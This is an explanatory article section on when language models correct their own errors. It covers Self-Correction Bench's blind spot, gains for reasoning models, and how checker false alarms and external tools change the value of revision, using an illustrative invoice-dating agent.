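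### Errors that a model can fix but doesn't

Models sometimes fail to correct errors they could fix. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) showed this by inserting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. If a model corrects "1 + 1 is 3" in a user's message but not in its own reply, the failure can't be due to a lack of knowledge.

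The blind spot is the share of the model's success on users' errors that disappears when the errors are its own. A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28.4% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of

$$1 - \frac{28.4}{80} = 64.5\%.$$

That was the average for 14 open models that weren't trained for extended reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. In the example, the blind spot would fall to about 7%, and the model would reach the right answer after its own errors about 74% of the time. "Wait" provides no facts about the question, so the models must already have had what they needed to correct these errors.

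Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. The polished answers used to train ordinary chat models seldom contain a mistake followed by a correction, while records of extended reasoning often do. Training one 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 reasoning records reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, even though very few of the records concerned mathematics, the subject of the test.

These results call for caution because the inserted errors were often much easier to spot than the ones models make themselves. Tsui also took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as a user's. The models still missed most of them, catching only 4.3 to 10.8%.

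The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so a model that revises more readily can't do harm by changing a right answer to a wrong one. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, which included right answers, models revised others' answers more often than their own, but harmful changes were about as common as helpful ones. A company that had a second copy of the agent review every invoice entry might catch more errors, but it would also have to count the correct entries that the reviewer changed.

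### Self-correction in reasoning models

Models trained for extended reasoning often correct themselves before they give an answer. In Tsui's tests, they had a small blind spot or none, and some corrected their own errors slightly better than a user's. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of inserted errors, and adding "Wait" after the error raised this to 79.3%. With extended reasoning, it recovered from 89.4%.

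A separate round of critique therefore has fewer errors left to fix. In 2025, Tie and colleagues found only marginal gains for most of the reasoning models they tested, and results from 2026 are mixed. Apart from its perfect score on the SAT puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro gained between 1 and 1.5 points on the two parts of BBEH, while GPT-5.2 lost about a point on MalAlgoQA. In Zhang's experiments on GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers but changed 31 correct answers to wrong ones.

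Zhang also found clear gains for some smaller reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rose by 6.5 points on GSM8K, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus by 7.3 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. But length limits could explain part of such gains. In the Phi-4 run on GSM8K, about half of the first attempts reached the limit before the model finished reasoning, so a second pass also let it reason for longer.

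Nearly all of this evidence concerns single questions. An agent that works over many steps may gain more from checking its work, because it can find information that wasn't in its prompt. Opening the second page of the invoice or running its program gives it new information without anyone having to supply it, as running unit tests did in Reflexion.

### Signals that make a loop reliable

The minimum outside information a self-critique loop can receive is whether an answer is right or wrong. With only this information, models in Tao and colleagues' experiment kept between 97% and 99.9% of their right answers, and accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with unaided revision. For the weaker models, most of the benefit came from leaving right answers alone. Repairing wrong answers required more information than the fact that they were wrong, which fits the results from DecompGym.

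A checker doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, but false alarms can do a lot of harm when most answers are already right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent enters 900 of 1,000 dates correctly, and a checker flags 80 of the 100 wrong ones. Revision fixes half of the wrong dates it is given and breaks a fifth of the right ones. It would therefore fix 40 dates, but if the checker also flagged 200 correct dates, revision would break 40 of those and cancel the gain.

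| Right dates flagged by mistake | Wrong dates fixed | Right dates broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (5%) | 40 | 9 | +31 |
| 270 (30%) | 40 | 54 | −14 |

The two checkers catch the same errors, but the one with more false alarms makes the accounts worse. A company that measured only how many errors its checker caught would miss the difference.

With external tools, self-critique can correct more wrong answers and spoil fewer right ones. Tie and colleagues found that RARR, a method that searches the web for evidence, corrected 47.1% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and made 4.5% of its right answers wrong. At those rates, revision improves any model whose initial accuracy is below about 91%, compared with 84% for Chain-of-Verification. Reflexion lowered GSM8K scores by 18.8 points without tools but raised them by 3.4 points with tools.

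Outside information can also come in before the agent starts work. Zhang trained small programs on questions with known answers to predict when revision would help, from signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% when such a program chose which answers to revise. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the program blocked the revisions, so the score stayed at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't show for every model that the test questions were kept separate from training.

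A signal also has to detect the particular mistake. A program that checks whether dates have the form year-month-day is completely reliable, but it would accept "2026-03-04" for the Milan invoice. The company's purchase records would be more useful. If they showed an order placed on 27 March, an invoice date of 4 March would be very unlikely, and the agent would have a reason to recheck the month.

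A wrong self-correction can do more harm if the agent stores lessons. Changing a correct date on one invoice causes one error, but if the agent then stores a rule based on that change, it could get the dates wrong on later invoices too.
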